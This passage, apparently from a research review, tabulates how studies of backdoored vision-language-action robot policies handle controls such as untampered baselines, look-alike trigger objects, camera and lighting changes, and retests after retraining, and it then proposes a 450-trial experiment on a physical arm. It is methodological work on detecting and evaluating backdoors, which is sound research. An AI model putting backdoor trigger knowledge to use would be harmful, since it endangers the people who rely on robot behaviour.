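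| Requirement | Done on a physical arm | Done in a simulator or on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy, tasks and trigger in both settings | None found | – |
| Untampered model with the trigger present | Zhou, Wei and colleagues; Bühler and Schutera | Huang and colleagues; *BadVLA* |
| Look-alike objects | None found | An and colleagues |
| Varied cameras or light | None found | Wang and colleagues |
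| Raw counts, given or recoverable | Wang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Bühler and Schutera; Fu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues; Fu and colleagues |
| Separate score for the chosen action | Wang and colleagues; *AttackVLA*; Huang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues; *AttackVLA* |
| Retest after retraining | Zhou, Wei and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |

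Huang and colleagues come closest overall, but they tested retraining only in the simulator. INFUSE has the best controls on hardware but reports no score for the chosen action. An and colleagues used the trigger cup, turned another way, as their look-alike. Syeda and Elmahallawy do not appear because their physical arm followed a script.

No study combines these requirements, but the time and equipment needed do not explain why. A team could run 50 trials in each of nine conditions: the backdoored and untampered models, each with and without the trigger; the backdoored model with an object resembling the trigger, with a moved camera, and under different light; and the retrained model with and without the trigger. At two minutes a trial, the 450 trials would take 15 hours. Bühler and Schutera ran 360 trials on a low-cost arm.
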